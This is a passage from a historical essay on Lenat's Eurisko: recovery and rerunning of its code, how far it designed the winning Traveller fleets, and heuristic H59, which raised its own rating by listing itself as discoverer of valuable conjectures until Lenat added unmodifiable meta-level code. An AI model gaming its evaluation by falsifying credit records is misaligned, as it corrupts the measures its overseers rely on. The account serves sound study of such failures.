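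Part of AM's code also exists on paper, in documents collected by Herbert Stoyan, who wrote a book on Lisp. White_Flame hoped to have the pages scanned and compared with the files. Eurisko doesn't appear to be in Stoyan's collection, so nobody can check its code this way. White_Flame found Eurisko's code dense and often uncommented, in the style of its time, and thought it "certainly looks like it might be complete", but this was a first impression, formed before anyone had tried to run the program.

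White_Flame's announcement has much less about Traveller. The title mentions it only in brackets, with a question mark. White_Flame confirms that there are Traveller files but names none of them and doesn't say whether they contain rules, a simulator, ship designs, logs of runs or only correspondence. Housman's annotated draft of the tournament rules, which comes from the same area, is a text document with no program in it.

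*Interlisp family*, a catalogue of historical Lisp software, relies on White_Flame's page for its statement that searchers found Lenat's source code for Traveller as well as for AM and Eurisko. That page uses the vaguer phrase "Traveller-related files", and the catalogue links to repositories only for AM and Eurisko. The catalogue is therefore not separate evidence that a Traveller program survives.

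In 2024, Traveller players understood that the people working on the code had promised to release the game material later. No such release has turned up, and neither has a published run or analysis of the material. SAILDART is public, so a formal release may not be necessary, but someone who understands both Interlisp and High Guard would still have to work out what the files do.

How much they could settle depends on what kind of files they are:

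| If the files include | Readers could check |
|---|---|
| Lenat's 146 Traveller units | Whether Eurisko worked from the rules as GDW printed them |
| A battle simulator | Whether a ship could fire on itself, or hold the line without weapons |
| Ship designs | How the Eurisko class developed, and perhaps what the 1982 fleet looked like |
| Logs of runs | Which changes the program made, and which ones Lenat typed in |

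The energy gun's unit would be a good one to check first, because Lenat printed it. If the files contain a unit with the same creation time, they probably descend from the version he was working on a month before the tournament. If its Worth is still at the starting value, that would suggest the copy was made before the simulated battles, or that Eurisko was restarted with the hand-written units.

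### Running Eurisko again

Eurisko is written in Interlisp, a dialect of Lisp. *Interlisp family* traces the dialect to a small Lisp system that L. Peter Deutsch wrote in the early 1960s, while still at high school. Interlisp first ran on large shared computers, and by the early 1980s programmers were also moving it to personal Lisp machines such as the Xerox Dolphin. A 1976 specification by J. Strother Moore had made such moves easier by defining a "virtual machine", the set of basic operations that a computer had to supply. Once a programmer had provided those, the rest of Interlisp could run on top of them, because its code was already available in a suitable form.

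Medley is a later version of the Interlisp that Xerox developed for its own machines. According to the Medley Interlisp Project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report*, a few of the original developers began reviving it in 2020. It now runs on modern computers and in a web browser, using a program called Maiko that emulates the old hardware. White_Flame knew people in the project and planned to find out what was possible. Another programmer, seveno4, then ran Eurisko under Medley "with almost no changes".

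The instructions that seveno4 published with Lenat's program are short. The user compiles a source file called EUR, loads the result and types (Eurisko), with an optional number from 0 to 100 that controls how much the program prints. The command (Snazzy) turns on a graphical display, and Ctrl-D stops the program. The instructions don't mention Traveller or report any discoveries.

The project's annual report also says that Eurisko is running on Medley. The Medley Interlisp Project's *What people are saying*, a page of press and blog mentions, links to a video in which Eugene Zaikonnikov introduces and demonstrates the program. The project naturally wants to show that famous old software works on its system, but the code and instructions are public, so anyone can repeat the test.

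Because seveno4 changed so little, the code that runs is nearly all Lenat's own, and a successful run is mostly the result of his work rather than a modern programmer's. The code also shows that Eurisko existed as a program, not only as a description in his papers. Readers can examine how it assigned credit to its heuristics, which is relevant to the story of the rule that credited itself.

Being able to run Eurisko doesn't show that it is good at anything. Someone could now give it another 500 hours in elementary mathematics and compare the results with Lenat's, although they would have to judge which new heuristics were valuable, as he did. Memory would be less of a constraint than it was for Lenat. When he wrote AM, his computer had 256k words of main memory, and Interlisp took up 140k of them. A shortage of memory would be a poor explanation if Eurisko still stopped producing good ideas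 on a modern computer.

A similar test for Traveller would need the game's units and a working simulator. Without them, a person can run Eurisko under Medley but can't use it to design a fleet.

### The missing Xerox image

The tournament work ran on a Xerox machine, and a former colleague of Lenat's believes that the saved memory image from it, a copy of everything in the Lisp system's memory at one moment, is lost. Most programs can simply be reloaded from their source files, but Eurisko created units and changed its own heuristics as it ran. Lenat's source files restore only what he had saved in them, so without the image, anything the program learned afterward is gone.

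The SAIL tapes are backups of SAIL's computer, so they would include work from a Xerox machine only if Lenat had copied it to SAIL. He did sometimes keep a program in more than one place, since he wrote in his thesis that AM was on SUMEX and White_Flame found it at SAIL. The Eurisko files could therefore be a copy of the Xerox version, but they could equally be an older version or one from 1983 or 1984, after the tournaments.

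The files ran easily in Medley, a descendant of Xerox's Interlisp, which suggests that they are closely related to the Xerox version. The graphical display is weaker evidence of this. Xerox's Interlisp had windows and a mouse, but SAIL's terminals could also show graphics, and seveno4 may have altered the command that turns the display on. Neither piece of evidence shows that the files date from the summer of 1981.

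If the image turned up, there is a fair chance someone could run it. The Medley project reports encouraging experiments with old memory images and with DarkStar, an emulator of the Xerox Dandelion workstation, though this work is not yet finished.

Eurisko files might also survive in backups of SUMEX. *Interlisp family* lists two that Thomas Rindfleisch preserved, one from 31 January 1982 and a final full backup from 25 February 1983. The catalogue includes only parts of them, from the Lisp system's directories. If the rest survives and includes Lenat's directory, it might hold copies of his files from between the two tournaments and from a few months after the second. Finding Eurisko there is unlikely, though, because nothing in the catalogue suggests that he kept it on SUMEX.

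The recovered files show that Eurisko existed and that it runs. Watching it work on mathematics cannot establish whether it produced the winning fleet. White_Flame's page repeats the already decades-old story of national wins two years in a row, but it cites no recovered file for it.

### The paper records

Stanford's library also has three documents from the period among the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist known for his work on expert systems. The most promising is a three-page report from May 1983, catalogued with a misspelt title as Hayes-Roth (1983), *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project*. The catalogue entry lists Michael Genesereth and Feigenbaum as contributors and places the report in a folder of reviews of the Heuristic Programming Project, but it does not summarise Barbara Hayes-Roth's conclusions.

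She wrote her review about ten months after the second tournament and more than a year before Johnson's article. Lenat was still working on the program and she could have asked him for a demonstration, so even one sentence in the review about what Eurisko had contributed to the fleets would be valuable. She would not be a fully independent witness, since this seems to have been an internal review by colleagues, but colleagues judging a project's progress have more reason to ask awkward questions than a journalist who has a good story.

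A printed email catalogued as Lenat (1982), *Eurisko Proposal Folder with draft proposal*, is dated 18 March 1982, between the two tournaments and six weeks after the date on Housman's draft. Lenat had good reason to make the 1981 win sound impressive in a proposal, so any praise of Eurisko there would add little to his published accounts. His plans would be more informative. If he wrote about preparing Eurisko for new tournament rules, that would be evidence that he had started well before the final announcement.

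The remaining document is a manuscript of Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics*, which the catalogue dates to 1981. Comparing it with the paper he published in 1982 could show whether he changed his claims about Eurisko after winning the Traveller tournament in July 1981. The comparison would be most useful if he finished the manuscript before the tournament, but the catalogue gives only the year.

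## How much of the design was Eurisko's

Lenat wrote that credit for the 1981 win should be "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", and that neither of them could have won alone. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the ratio, but he describes how he worked with the program. He left it running overnight on one or more Xerox machines, designing fleets and fighting simulated battles. Each morning, after about twelve hours of machine time, he deleted the heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded "those he understood and liked". A heuristic's survival therefore depended partly on his taste, not only on whether the fleets that followed it won.

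Lenat gave the same ratio in both of his main accounts, but he gave the program more credit in the later one. In 1982 he wrote that the organisers had changed the rules because of oddities that Eurisko, "working with the author", had found. In 1983 he dropped that phrase and added that the program had come up with all the innovative designs and design rules, and had recognised the significance of most of them. By his account, his own part was to see the significance of the rest and to catch faulty rules that Eurisko would have taken far too long to correct.

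This passage is hard to reconcile with the ratio. If Eurisko produced every new idea and would eventually have fixed its own mistakes, Lenat mostly saved it time, and it could eventually have won alone. Lenat's 60% may include writing the program and typing in the game's rules. In that case the ratio describes the whole project and is weak evidence of who designed the ships.

Johnson quotes the ratio, but later writers tend to leave it out, and some make claims that Lenat's papers contradict. Gladwell (2009) says in *How David Beats Goliath* that Lenat gave Eurisko no advice and let it work everything out for itself. *When Underdogs Break the Rules*, a blog post about the article, repeats Gladwell's line that the program "knew nothing but the rule book". According to the papers, Lenat steered Eurisko by deleting and rewarding heuristics every morning. He also gave it a starting fleet of twenty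 large ships with huge guns, much like the fleets that most entrants brought.

### Hours and battles

Lenat first reported that the work took roughly 500 processor hours on a Xerox Dolphin. In his 1983 paper he gives 1,300 hours on the Xerox 1100, another name for the same model. The two totals are compatible, because he submitted the 1983 paper after the second tournament and the extra 800 hours could include work on the 1982 fleet.

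Only Johnson gives a number of battles, about 10,000, and he attributes them all to the first fleet. Gladwell says the program ran for about a month, ten hours a night, on a hundred computers, which comes to about 30,000 computer-hours.

| Account | Processor hours | Average time for each of 10,000 battles |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat, 1982 | 500 | 3 minutes |
| Lenat, 1983 | 1,300 | 7.8 minutes |
| Gladwell, 2009 | 30,000 | 3 hours |

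A simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so an average of three is possible only if most battles ran close to the minimum. Even at two minutes each, the battles would have used 333 of the 500 hours, leaving 167 for designing the fleets and comparing the results.

Many battles could have been short, because Eurisko didn't have to fight them to the end. Lenat had added three heuristics for managing a simulation, which let Eurisko project a winner if one side's advantage kept growing, or a draw if the two sides' strengths hardly changed for several rounds. Lenat's opponents made similar projections by hand. In his 1982 paper, the first opponent resigns after a single exchange of fire, so the four-round battle that Johnson describes is probably also a projection rather than a record of that match.

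Still, 10,000 battles fit more comfortably into 1,300 hours. Johnson may have taken a total for both years and applied it to the first.

Gladwell's figure is sixty times Lenat's original total, so it can't be right if the other figures are even roughly correct. The hundred computers may have been used for a different project. Lenat wrote that Eurisko's work on microchip design took ten times as much processor time as its work on fleets, and he could easily have confused the two after nearly thirty years.

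The printed units also show that Lenat was still entering basic weapons a month before the tournament. He created the unit for the energy gun late in the afternoon of 4 June 1981, and the one for its chances of hitting 14 minutes later, both by copying and editing existing units for missiles. Eurisko therefore can't have run with the full set of weapons before that evening.

That left about 29 nights. One machine running twelve hours a night would have run for 348 hours, so Lenat needed a second machine on some nights to reach 500, which agrees with his "one or more". If Johnson's number is right, the program ran about 345 battles a night. Lenat can't have studied that many every morning. He must have relied on the program's ratings and rules to learn what had happened, so the rules were useful as a summary even if they did little to guide the search.

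### What Lenat typed in

The 1983 paper names all 146 units that Lenat added by hand for Traveller. About forty contain the word "damage", and most of the others concern weapons, defences and the numbers needed to hit, so Eurisko evidently had a detailed model of combat.

The list has much less about designing a fleet within the rules. No unit is named after prices, the budget, drop tanks, refuelling, repairs or the reserve line. Lenat says the program discarded illegal fleets before simulating them, so it must have had at least some of these rules, perhaps inside the general units for ships and fleets or in ordinary code. But the main ships needed drop tanks to have room for their armour, and nothing in the paper shows that Eurisko could have thought of using them. Lenat may have supplied that idea himself.

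Three names on the list, Juggernaut, Scooter and Missler, sound like types of ship, perhaps a giant, a small fast craft and a missile carrier. Lenat doesn't explain them. If he typed them in before the first run, he may have given Eurisko rough versions of the missile ship and the lifeboat he later credited to the program. They could also be test cases for the simulator, or names he added to the list later. If the units survive among the recovered Traveller files, their creation dates might show which explanation is right.

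The number of units Eurisko created is a poor measure of its contribution. Johnson writes that heuristics' names gradually filled more of the creator slots, a sign that the program was creating concepts on its own. But Lenat says that more than a hundred of its new concepts in this field were "trivially synthesized". Each consisted of a task for working on a concept he had typed in and a record of when the program had done so.

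### Rules, search or Lenat

Lenat attributed the win to rules of design that Eurisko learned and that then guided its search. Sceptics have suggested two alternatives. One is that the simulator mattered most, so any program that altered fleets and kept the winners would have reached much the same design. The other is that Lenat did the thinking and used Eurisko to run battles that would have been tedious to fight by hand.

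Lenat published only a few of the rules that Eurisko is supposed to have learned. The most general one says that the best choice in fleet design is almost always "nearly—but not quite—extreme". His examples are an agility of 2, just above the minimum, a single weapon of each small type instead of none or many, and the number of ships, which he gives as 93 out of a permitted 95 in 1982 and as 96 out of 100 in 1983. The rule doesn't fit the most important feature of the fleet, because the main ships had as much armour as the game allowed, and a program that had followed the rule consistently would have built a worse fleet.

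Lenat says that the same rule helped in 1982, when it quickly led Eurisko to a ship with practically no defence. He also states outright in this paper that most of the second fleet was "very fast and completely unarmored", another extreme choice. Players have mostly spoken only of a hint of this. The rule may have encouraged Eurisko to try unusual designs, but it describes the winning ones poorly.

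Another published rule is not to carry many weapons that are useless at one of the two ranges. Lenat thought it a good rule but admitted that Eurisko had reached it by mistake. Energy guns had been losing mainly because of heavy armour, not their short range.

The lifeboat is a better example of learning. After this ship was discovered by accident, Eurisko adopted a policy of including one, and a very general rule then led it to look for something that could destroy the lifeboat, which produced the Queller. Lenat says the Queller would never have entered the fleet except to guard against an enemy who had also thought of the lifeboat, so a search that only kept whatever beat the last opponent could well have missed it. This is the best evidence that Eurisko learned something, but it concerns ships that never fired a shot in the tournament.

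The 75 ships that won the earlier rounds seem to have come from a simpler process. In Lenat's account, the first changes to the starting fleet were random, and patterns soon appeared: fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. A program can benefit from such patterns without stating them as rules if it makes a change, simulates a battle and keeps the winner. This method is called hill climbing.

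Lenat argued that there were too many possible fleets for a systematic search or for Monte Carlo methods, which sample designs at random. That is true, but hill climbing examines only designs close to the current one. If a ship has 50 parameters with ten possible values each, there are 450 ways to change a single parameter. For a fleet with six classes of ship, there are 2,700. A program could try each of these changes more than three times in 10,000 battles.

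Some improvements only work in combination, though. Adding armour to a ship with no spare room makes it illegal, and adding drop tanks without using the space they free gains little. Hill climbing can therefore get stuck on a design that no single change improves, even when a much better one exists. Lenat reports that the game's designers had made the same kind of mistake with linear programming, which finds the best mix of resources when costs and benefits rise in proportion. They had concluded that about twenty huge ships were ideal. But benefits in High Guard are often not proportional, since a little more armour can make a whole class of weapons nearly useless.

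The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Eurisko's simulations of biological evolution, and it supports Lenat's explanation. When mutations were random, the simulated animals hardly improved. Eurisko then identified which changes tended to occur together in successful offspring and used those patterns to guide further mutations. In one generation, an animal acquired thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. The same technique could have linked drop tanks to armour. But Lenat gives no numbers for this comparison, and random changes evidently worked better in Traveller than in these simulations, since he says useful patterns emerged there soon after the start.

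The case for Lenat as the real designer begins with his own estimate that he deserved 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Sceptics think even 40% is probably too generous to Eurisko, since Lenat was promoting the program. Eurisko also had limits when left to itself. In one run it gave Traveller a separate agenda, worked through it for days and ran out of things to try.

On the other hand, Lenat says that his original intuition was to build a moderate number of large ships with enormous guns, and he gave Eurisko a fleet of that kind. If so, he didn't start out knowing the winning design, but he could have learned it from Eurisko's results. One online commenter compares the win to playing the board game Risk on a computer in the 1980s, when faster games made it much easier to see the value of holding Australia early. After reading Eurisko's results for a few weeks, an intelligent beginner would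 probably have noticed that armour was winning.

A simulator, a fairly simple search and a person checking the results each morning could have produced the 75 main ships, and the runner-up had come close to the same design without Eurisko. Eurisko's learned rules may have made the process faster, but Lenat's papers don't show that they were necessary.

### The earlier dispute over AM

All of this assumes that Lenat described Eurisko accurately, and critics had already questioned his description of AM. In a case study of AM, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They also objected to research that relies on large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, because it gives other researchers little to build on.

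Lenat knew of the criticism long before it was published. In a draft reply dated 29 October 1982, which survives among his Stanford files, he admits that parts of his thesis were sloppy, including headings that gave the wrong location for some rules, and says that his critics had correctly guessed how the program really worked. The thesis listed 243 heuristics, but by his new count AM's code contained about 150, some of them very large, because he had sometimes printed one lump of code as several rules.

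Lenat conceded some points but maintained that AM's control structure worked as he had reported and that the missing detail was in the rules. He agreed with the general moral, but wished the two critics had chosen somebody else's program.

The draft also identifies writing and testing tiny Lisp programs as a fundamental source of AM's power. Lenat and Brown begin the published reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by describing AM's large body of heuristics as its source of power. The same uncertainty applies to the fleet, which may have succeeded because of the heuristics or because of the basic process of making small changes and testing them.

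The dispute shows that Lenat's published descriptions could be tidier than his code, and that he admitted this when someone checked. It gives no reason to think that he invented results. Ritchie and Hanna could check AM because the thesis printed its rules in an appendix, but Lenat never published a comparable list of the design rules that Eurisko learned for Traveller.

Researchers disagreed about how well Lenat had followed up his own work. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, credits him with using Eurisko to explain and correct AM's problems, at a time when most AI projects were forgotten after a few successful examples. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded or failed.

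Dietterich's verdict is a little harsh. Lenat's thesis describes experiments on AM, including tests of whether the Worth numbers needed fine tuning and what happened when he removed certain concepts. He tested Eurisko in a similar way at least once. Given made-up data about American incomes, the program had conjectured that the middle class spends everything it earns. When Lenat removed a heuristic that invented new kinds of slot, Eurisko no longer made the conjecture. He reports no such test for Traveller.

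### A test that nobody seems to have run

Chris Hallquist proposed a test on LessWrong, which was to try to repeat Lenat's success with publicly known methods, such as machine learning and genetic programming, in which a computer breeds solutions by mutation and selection. He suspected that the win revealed more about TCS than about Eurisko, because the game might be easy to beat for anyone who could simulate enough battles. If those methods failed, that would be evidence that Eurisko had something special.

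No results from such an attempt have turned up, and the closest projects didn't involve fleets. Haase reimplemented Eurisko at MIT as a program called Cyrano, which started from set theory and arrived at numbers. The programmer seveno4 got Lenat's recovered code running, but without the Traveller material.

Hallquist's test would show whether ordinary search can solve the game, but not what happened in 1981. A modern computer could run millions of battles, so it might succeed through speed alone where Lenat's machine would have needed guidance. A fairer experiment would start every version of the program with Lenat's twenty-ship fleet and limit each to 10,000 battles. Each version would need several runs because the dice rolls vary. The resulting fleets could then fight one another and the 1981 winning fleet.

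| Version of the program | If learned rules were essential | If simple search is enough | If Lenat did the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns rules, works alone | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Changes fleets at random and keeps winners, works alone | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Changes fleets at random, with a person reviewing each night's results | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Learns rules, with a person reviewing them | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

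If Lenat is right that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone, both versions that work alone should instead fail. Whoever reviews the results would have to know the rules but not the winning design. Such a person may be hard to find, since anyone interested in the experiment has probably read about Eurisko.

A second experiment could test whether the learned rules carried over to 1982. The experimenter would raise the technology level from 12 to 13, then start one copy of the program with the rules it had learned at level 12 and another without them. If the rules were as general as Johnson says, the first copy should need far fewer battles to find a strong fleet.

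The version that changes fleets at random would be the easiest to build because it needs only the rulebooks and a simulator, not Lenat's code. If it regularly produced fleets of dozens of heavily armoured missile ships within 10,000 battles, learned rules would not be necessary to explain how Lenat won.

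## The heuristic that credited itself

Lenat could only estimate how to divide the credit for the fleet between himself and Eurisko, but the program recorded which of its heuristics had led to each new idea. By Lenat's account, one heuristic received a very high rating from these records without contributing anything.

### Two accounts from Lenat

The earliest known account is a single paragraph on page 90 of Lenat's long 1983 paper. He calls the heuristic H59 and says it was one of the first Eurisko synthesized. It soon had "nearly the highest Worth possible (999)". Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what it was doing that was so good. They monitored it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

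The wording leaves some doubt about whether 999 was H59's rating or the highest possible rating. Since ratings could go up to 1000, 999 was probably H59's rating.

Lenat and Brown presented a five-page version of their reassessment at a conference in 1983, a year before the longer article. Any account of H59 in the shorter version would be later than Lenat's August 1982 manuscript but would still come from Lenat.

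Johnson tells the story again at the end of his 1984 article, and several details differ.

| | Lenat, 1983 | Johnson, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the heuristic | H59 | None given |
| When it appeared | Among the first that Eurisko made | "During one run" |
| Its rating | 999, reached quickly | Kept rising |
| What it looked for | New conjectures with a high Worth | The new concepts with the highest Worth |
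| What it did | Added its name to the discoverers | Put its name in their My Creator slots |
| Remedy | A small layer of protected code | Not mentioned |

Both accounts come from Lenat. The rising number is probably from Johnson's interview with him, because the paper doesn't describe anyone watching it climb.

The difference between conjectures and concepts is small, because Eurisko stored both as units with their own Worth. It matters more whether H59 added itself to a list of discoverers or overwrote a slot that held a single name. Adding itself would have meant sharing the credit with the real discoverers, while overwriting the slot would have taken it from them. Lenat, whose account is earlier and more technical, says "one of the discoverers", which implies a list.

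Johnson ends the anecdote by saying that the heuristic "in effect, had learned how to cheat". The phrase misleads readers who forget the words "in effect". Eurisko produced a rule, H59, that happened to credit itself, and the rating system rewarded it. H59 didn't try other methods before settling on this one. Lenat calls the episode a "bug", in quotation marks, and the general problem "finessing" the program's method of evaluation.

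He then describes a second bug. During an experiment he calls daring but ill-advised, Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. Luckily, Eurisko chose this heuristic, also machine-made, as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem. H59, however, would have kept its high rating for as long as good conjectures kept appearing.

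### How a heuristic earned credit

The paper gives little detail about how credit worked. The recovered files contain more because they include logs of Eurisko running in March 1981, about three months before the tournament. Lenat (1981) recorded one of these logs in the early hours of 20 March.

The run starts with perfect squares. Eurisko had no examples of them, so a heuristic called H7 proposed a task to find some. The log prints the task as a short list containing its priority (825), the unit and slot to work on, the reason for it, and the tag "CreditTo H7". Another heuristic, H10, then proposed collecting results of the squaring operation first, in a task tagged "CreditTo H10". Eurisko found 200 results and used them to fill in 200 perfect squares.

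Several heuristics could share the credit for a task. H1 is roughly the rule that if an operation occasionally gives valuable results but more than four-fifths of them are bad, Eurisko should look for more specialised versions of the operation. Eurisko applied H1 to H1 itself and proposed a task with the tag "CreditTo H1". It then used H3 to choose which part of H1 to change, and the tag became "CreditTo H3 H1". The task produced a new heuristic, H1-1.

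New units had their own record of credit. Lenat interrupted the run to look at a heuristic called H2, so the log contains part of its code. H2 looks up the "Creditors" of all the units that a task has just created and combines them in one list, so a unit could evidently have more than one. This fits Lenat's description of H59 as one of several discoverers. Johnson may have written "My Creator" because he had seen that slot in the 1983 paper, or Lenat may have replaced Creditors with MyCreator between 1981 and 1983.

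H2 uses the record to find heuristics that produce nothing useful. Its short description is "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". It looks for creditors that Eurisko has applied a number of times without ever getting a useful result. If the Worth of such a heuristic has fallen to 175 or less, H2 deletes it. Eurisko first runs a set of "hindsight" rules on the failed heuristic, presumably to learn from the mistake.

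Credit therefore passed through several stages:

1. A heuristic proposed a task, and its name went into the task's tag.
2. The task created a new unit, and the program recorded the heuristics responsible as the unit's Creditors.
3. Eurisko tested the unit, and its Worth rose or fell.
4. The program traced the result back through the record and changed the Worth of the heuristics named there.
5. Heuristics with a higher Worth had more influence on what Eurisko did next.

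The log shows the first stage directly, and H2's code shows the program using the record to find heuristics to delete. It doesn't print the code that rewarded successful heuristics, but Lenat's story about H59 makes sense only if such code existed.

H59 could exploit this arrangement because the record was ordinary data. Any heuristic could change the slots of any unit, including the slot naming its creator. When Eurisko traced credit back from a valuable conjecture, it read that slot and had no separate history to check it against, so it could not distinguish a name H59 had added afterwards from one that belonged there.

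H59 added its name only to conjectures that already had a high Worth, so it received credit with very little risk of blame. If it had added its name to every new unit, it would have shared the blame for the bad ones, and H2 might eventually have deleted it.

### What a high rating was worth

A simple example shows how quickly this could work. The numbers are invented, because Lenat's account of H59 doesn't give the real reward rule. Suppose each heuristic starts with a Worth of 500. Each time Eurisko makes a valuable conjecture, the Worth of every heuristic listed as a discoverer rises one-fifth of the way to 1000. A heuristic credited only for conjectures it helped make is listed on one valuable conjecture in ten, while H59 adds its name to all of them.

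| Valuable conjectures so far | Worth of the honest heuristic | Worth of H59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 600 | 946 |
| 20 | 680 | 994 |
| 30 | 744 | 999 |

After *n* credits, the Worth in this example is 1000 − 500 × 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. After thirty conjectures, the honest heuristic has three credits and H59 has thirty. A different reward would change how fast Worth rises, but H59 would still rank higher as long as every credit raised a heuristic's Worth.

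Two real formulas in the March log show why a heuristic's rating mattered. When H1 proposed a task about some unit *f*, it set the task's priority to the average of its own Worth and the Worth of *f*. If *f* had a Worth of 500, the example's numbers would give a priority of 622 to a task proposed by the heuristic with the deserved rating, and about 750 to one proposed by H59. An undeserved rating could therefore push better proposals down the agenda.

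The other formula set the Worth of a new conjecture. If *p* is the share of *f*'s results that were good, H1 calculated

Worth of the conjecture = ½ × [closeness of *p* to 0.1 + ½ × (Worth of H1 + Worth of *f*)].

The log doesn't show how H1 measured closeness. But if the inner average is an ordinary one, as its name suggests, a quarter of H1's Worth goes into the rating of every conjecture it makes. Raising H1's Worth by 100 would add 25 to the rating of its next conjecture before Eurisko had tested it. Ratings could therefore reinforce themselves even when every heuristic received the correct credit.

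H59 is not supposed to have proposed tasks or conjectures of its own, so these formulas might not have applied to it directly. But it would have appeared to succeed constantly, and a good record had led Eurisko to make a variant of H12, so Eurisko might have made variants of H59 too. In the log, copies of H1 started with about the same Worth as H1 unless the program happened to change that number. Variants of H59 might likewise have started near 999, whether or not they did anything useful. Lenat doesn't say that this happened, but it would have been a good reason to fix the problem quickly.

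### Misplaced credit in the March logs

The log of 20 March contains a small error of the same kind. After Eurisko had made five copies of H1, numbered H1-1 to H1-5, it ran all six heuristics on H1. Each one made a conjecture and proposed a task. Five of the tasks are tagged with the correct name. The sixth came from H1-2, but its tag credits H1.

The cause appears earlier in the log. Eurisko had made H1-2 by copying H1 and altering the part that adds tasks to the agenda, which also contains the CreditTo tag. The new code adds a different kind of task but still lists H1 as the heuristic to credit, so H1 received credit for a task that H1-2 proposed.

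H1's Worth rose at about this time, from 705 when Eurisko worked on task 143 to 707 when it reached task 151. In between, the program created four new units. Two of them came from tasks credited to H1, and one of those two was H1-2's proposal. It is unclear whether that proposal earned H1 a point it didn't deserve. The rise would fit a rule of one point per credit, but the priority of an earlier task suggests that H1 had started at 703, and five credited units had raised it by only two points before task 143. Either the rule was more complicated, or something else also affected the rating.

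Later, in task 153, Eurisko altered the same piece of code again and produced a heuristic called H1-11, whose tag gives credit to H1-2. (In the log's one-line summary, the inserted name is H1-4, but the code printed below it has H1-2.) H1-11 and H1-2 had no special connection. A nearly random edit had changed which heuristic would receive the credit for H1-11's work.

Other edits affected the ratings. One copy of H1 used the Worth of H1-2 instead of its own to rate new conjectures, and another stored the rating in a slot called Worth-2. Eurisko also changed the number in a Worth slot at least five times when it made a copy. The new numbers were all lower, probably because the program was looking for more specialised versions and treated a smaller number as more specialised.

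A log of 29 March in SAILDART (1981) shows Eurisko altering the same part of H1 once more. The credit tag survived that change, but it was again in code that Eurisko could edit.

These errors make Lenat's story more believable because they show that the program often changed the code that assigned credit, and that wrong names could get into it unintentionally. H59 is still a more complicated case. It had to recognise a valuable conjecture and then add its own name to an existing record. The errors in the log only put another heuristic's name on a new task, and none of them helped the heuristic that made the error.

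H2 already had some of what H59 needed, since it ran at the end of a task and looked up the creators of the new units. A few changes could have turned a rule like that, which looked for bad creators, into one that listed itself among the good ones. But no source records which heuristic H59 came from, and Lenat doesn't print H59's code.

### The protected code

Lenat writes that this kind of finessing was "particularly difficult to prevent". A rule against it, such as one that removed a heuristic's name from any unit it hadn't helped to make, would also have been a unit, so other heuristics could have changed or deleted it.

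Moving the check into ordinary Lisp code was not much safer. Eurisko had units describing about half of its own functions, and it modified some of its code. It once noticed that the Lisp test EQ was a faster, stricter version of EQUAL and replaced one with the other in places. Most such changes were useless or introduced errors, but they show that Eurisko could potentially have changed a safeguard even if Lenat had written it in Lisp.

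When a heuristic stored a value in a slot, it could also supply a justification, which was useful for judging how accurate the value was. This would not necessarily have helped with H59, because the heuristic provided the justification itself and could have supplied a bad one or none.

Lenat eventually added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He doesn't say which functions it contained. The most natural choice would be the code that recorded each unit's creator, since it could record which heuristic was running when the unit appeared and reject later additions. Protecting only the Worth slot would not have stopped H59, because the normal accounting, not H59 itself, changed its Worth once its name was in the record.

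The remedy went against Eurisko's design. In the same paper, Lenat explains that the program made no distinction between rules and rules about rules, and that he had stored even its control procedure as units so that Eurisko could improve it. He admits that its attempts to do so had always caused bugs. After H59, he accepted that Eurisko had to be prevented from changing at least some of its code.

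Even with protected records, a heuristic could have gained undeserved credit in other ways, for example by playing a small, unnecessary part in many tasks and having its name legitimately added to each tag. Deciding whether a contribution had mattered would have required a better theory of credit, which Lenat doesn't claim to have had.

The March logs show that Eurisko could still alter the CreditTo tags inside its heuristics at the end of that month. If the protected code covered these tags, Lenat wrote it later. If it covered only the record attached to each finished unit, he may already have written it by then.

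### Whether it happened in a Traveller run

No source places H59 in a Traveller run. Lenat tells the story in the part of his paper about heuretics, his name for the study of heuristics, not in the long section on the fleets. Johnson tells it after describing Eurisko's work on microchips and Lisp, and says only that it happened "during one run".

Still, readers understandably connect the two. Just before the anecdote, Lenat explains that Eurisko finds "new concepts and conjectures in, say, naval fleet design", as well as new heuristics in that field. A quick reader could take H59 to be one of those heuristics, although "say" shows that fleet design is only an example. Johnson introduces the My Creator slot while explaining how the Traveller concepts developed, so when a heuristic later writes its name in those slots, a reader naturally pictures this happening in the same run.

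Once that connection exists, a retelling can describe H59 as a game-playing agent that cheated to get points, which has little to do with either account. H59 was one of Eurisko's many rules, and it had no opponent. The number that rose was a rating Eurisko used to manage its own work, not a game score. Separately, the fleets did exploit loopholes in the tournament rules, but H59 would have done nothing to make a fleet stronger.

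Lenat's statement that H59 was among the first heuristics Eurisko synthesized also suggests that it did not come from the Traveller work. He says that mathematics was the first field he gave the program, and he was still typing in Traveller's basic weapons in June 1981. By then Eurisko had been making new heuristics for at least two and a half months. The March logs concern mathematics and the heuristics themselves. The log that Lenat (1981) recorded on 24 March begins with perfect squares again.

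The number in H59's name might help to date the event more closely. On 20 March, Eurisko's starting heuristics were H1 to H12 and one called HAvoid. Lenat later added three to manage simulated battles, H61, H62 and H63. If he numbered heuristics in order, H59 appeared between these two groups, in the spring of 1981 and just before the Traveller work.

That dating assumes that H59's number shows when the heuristic was created, which is doubtful. In March, Eurisko named new heuristics after their parents, as in H1-2, instead of giving them new numbers. Lenat also reused numbers, since the H1 in the log is a different rule from the H1 in his 1982 paper. H59 could be a label from another version of the program, or one he assigned when he wrote the article.

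If H59 existed while Eurisko was designing fleets, Lenat's morning reviews of the heuristics should have limited the damage. A rule rated 999 would have been near the top of any list, and Lenat had already noticed this one because he couldn't explain its success.

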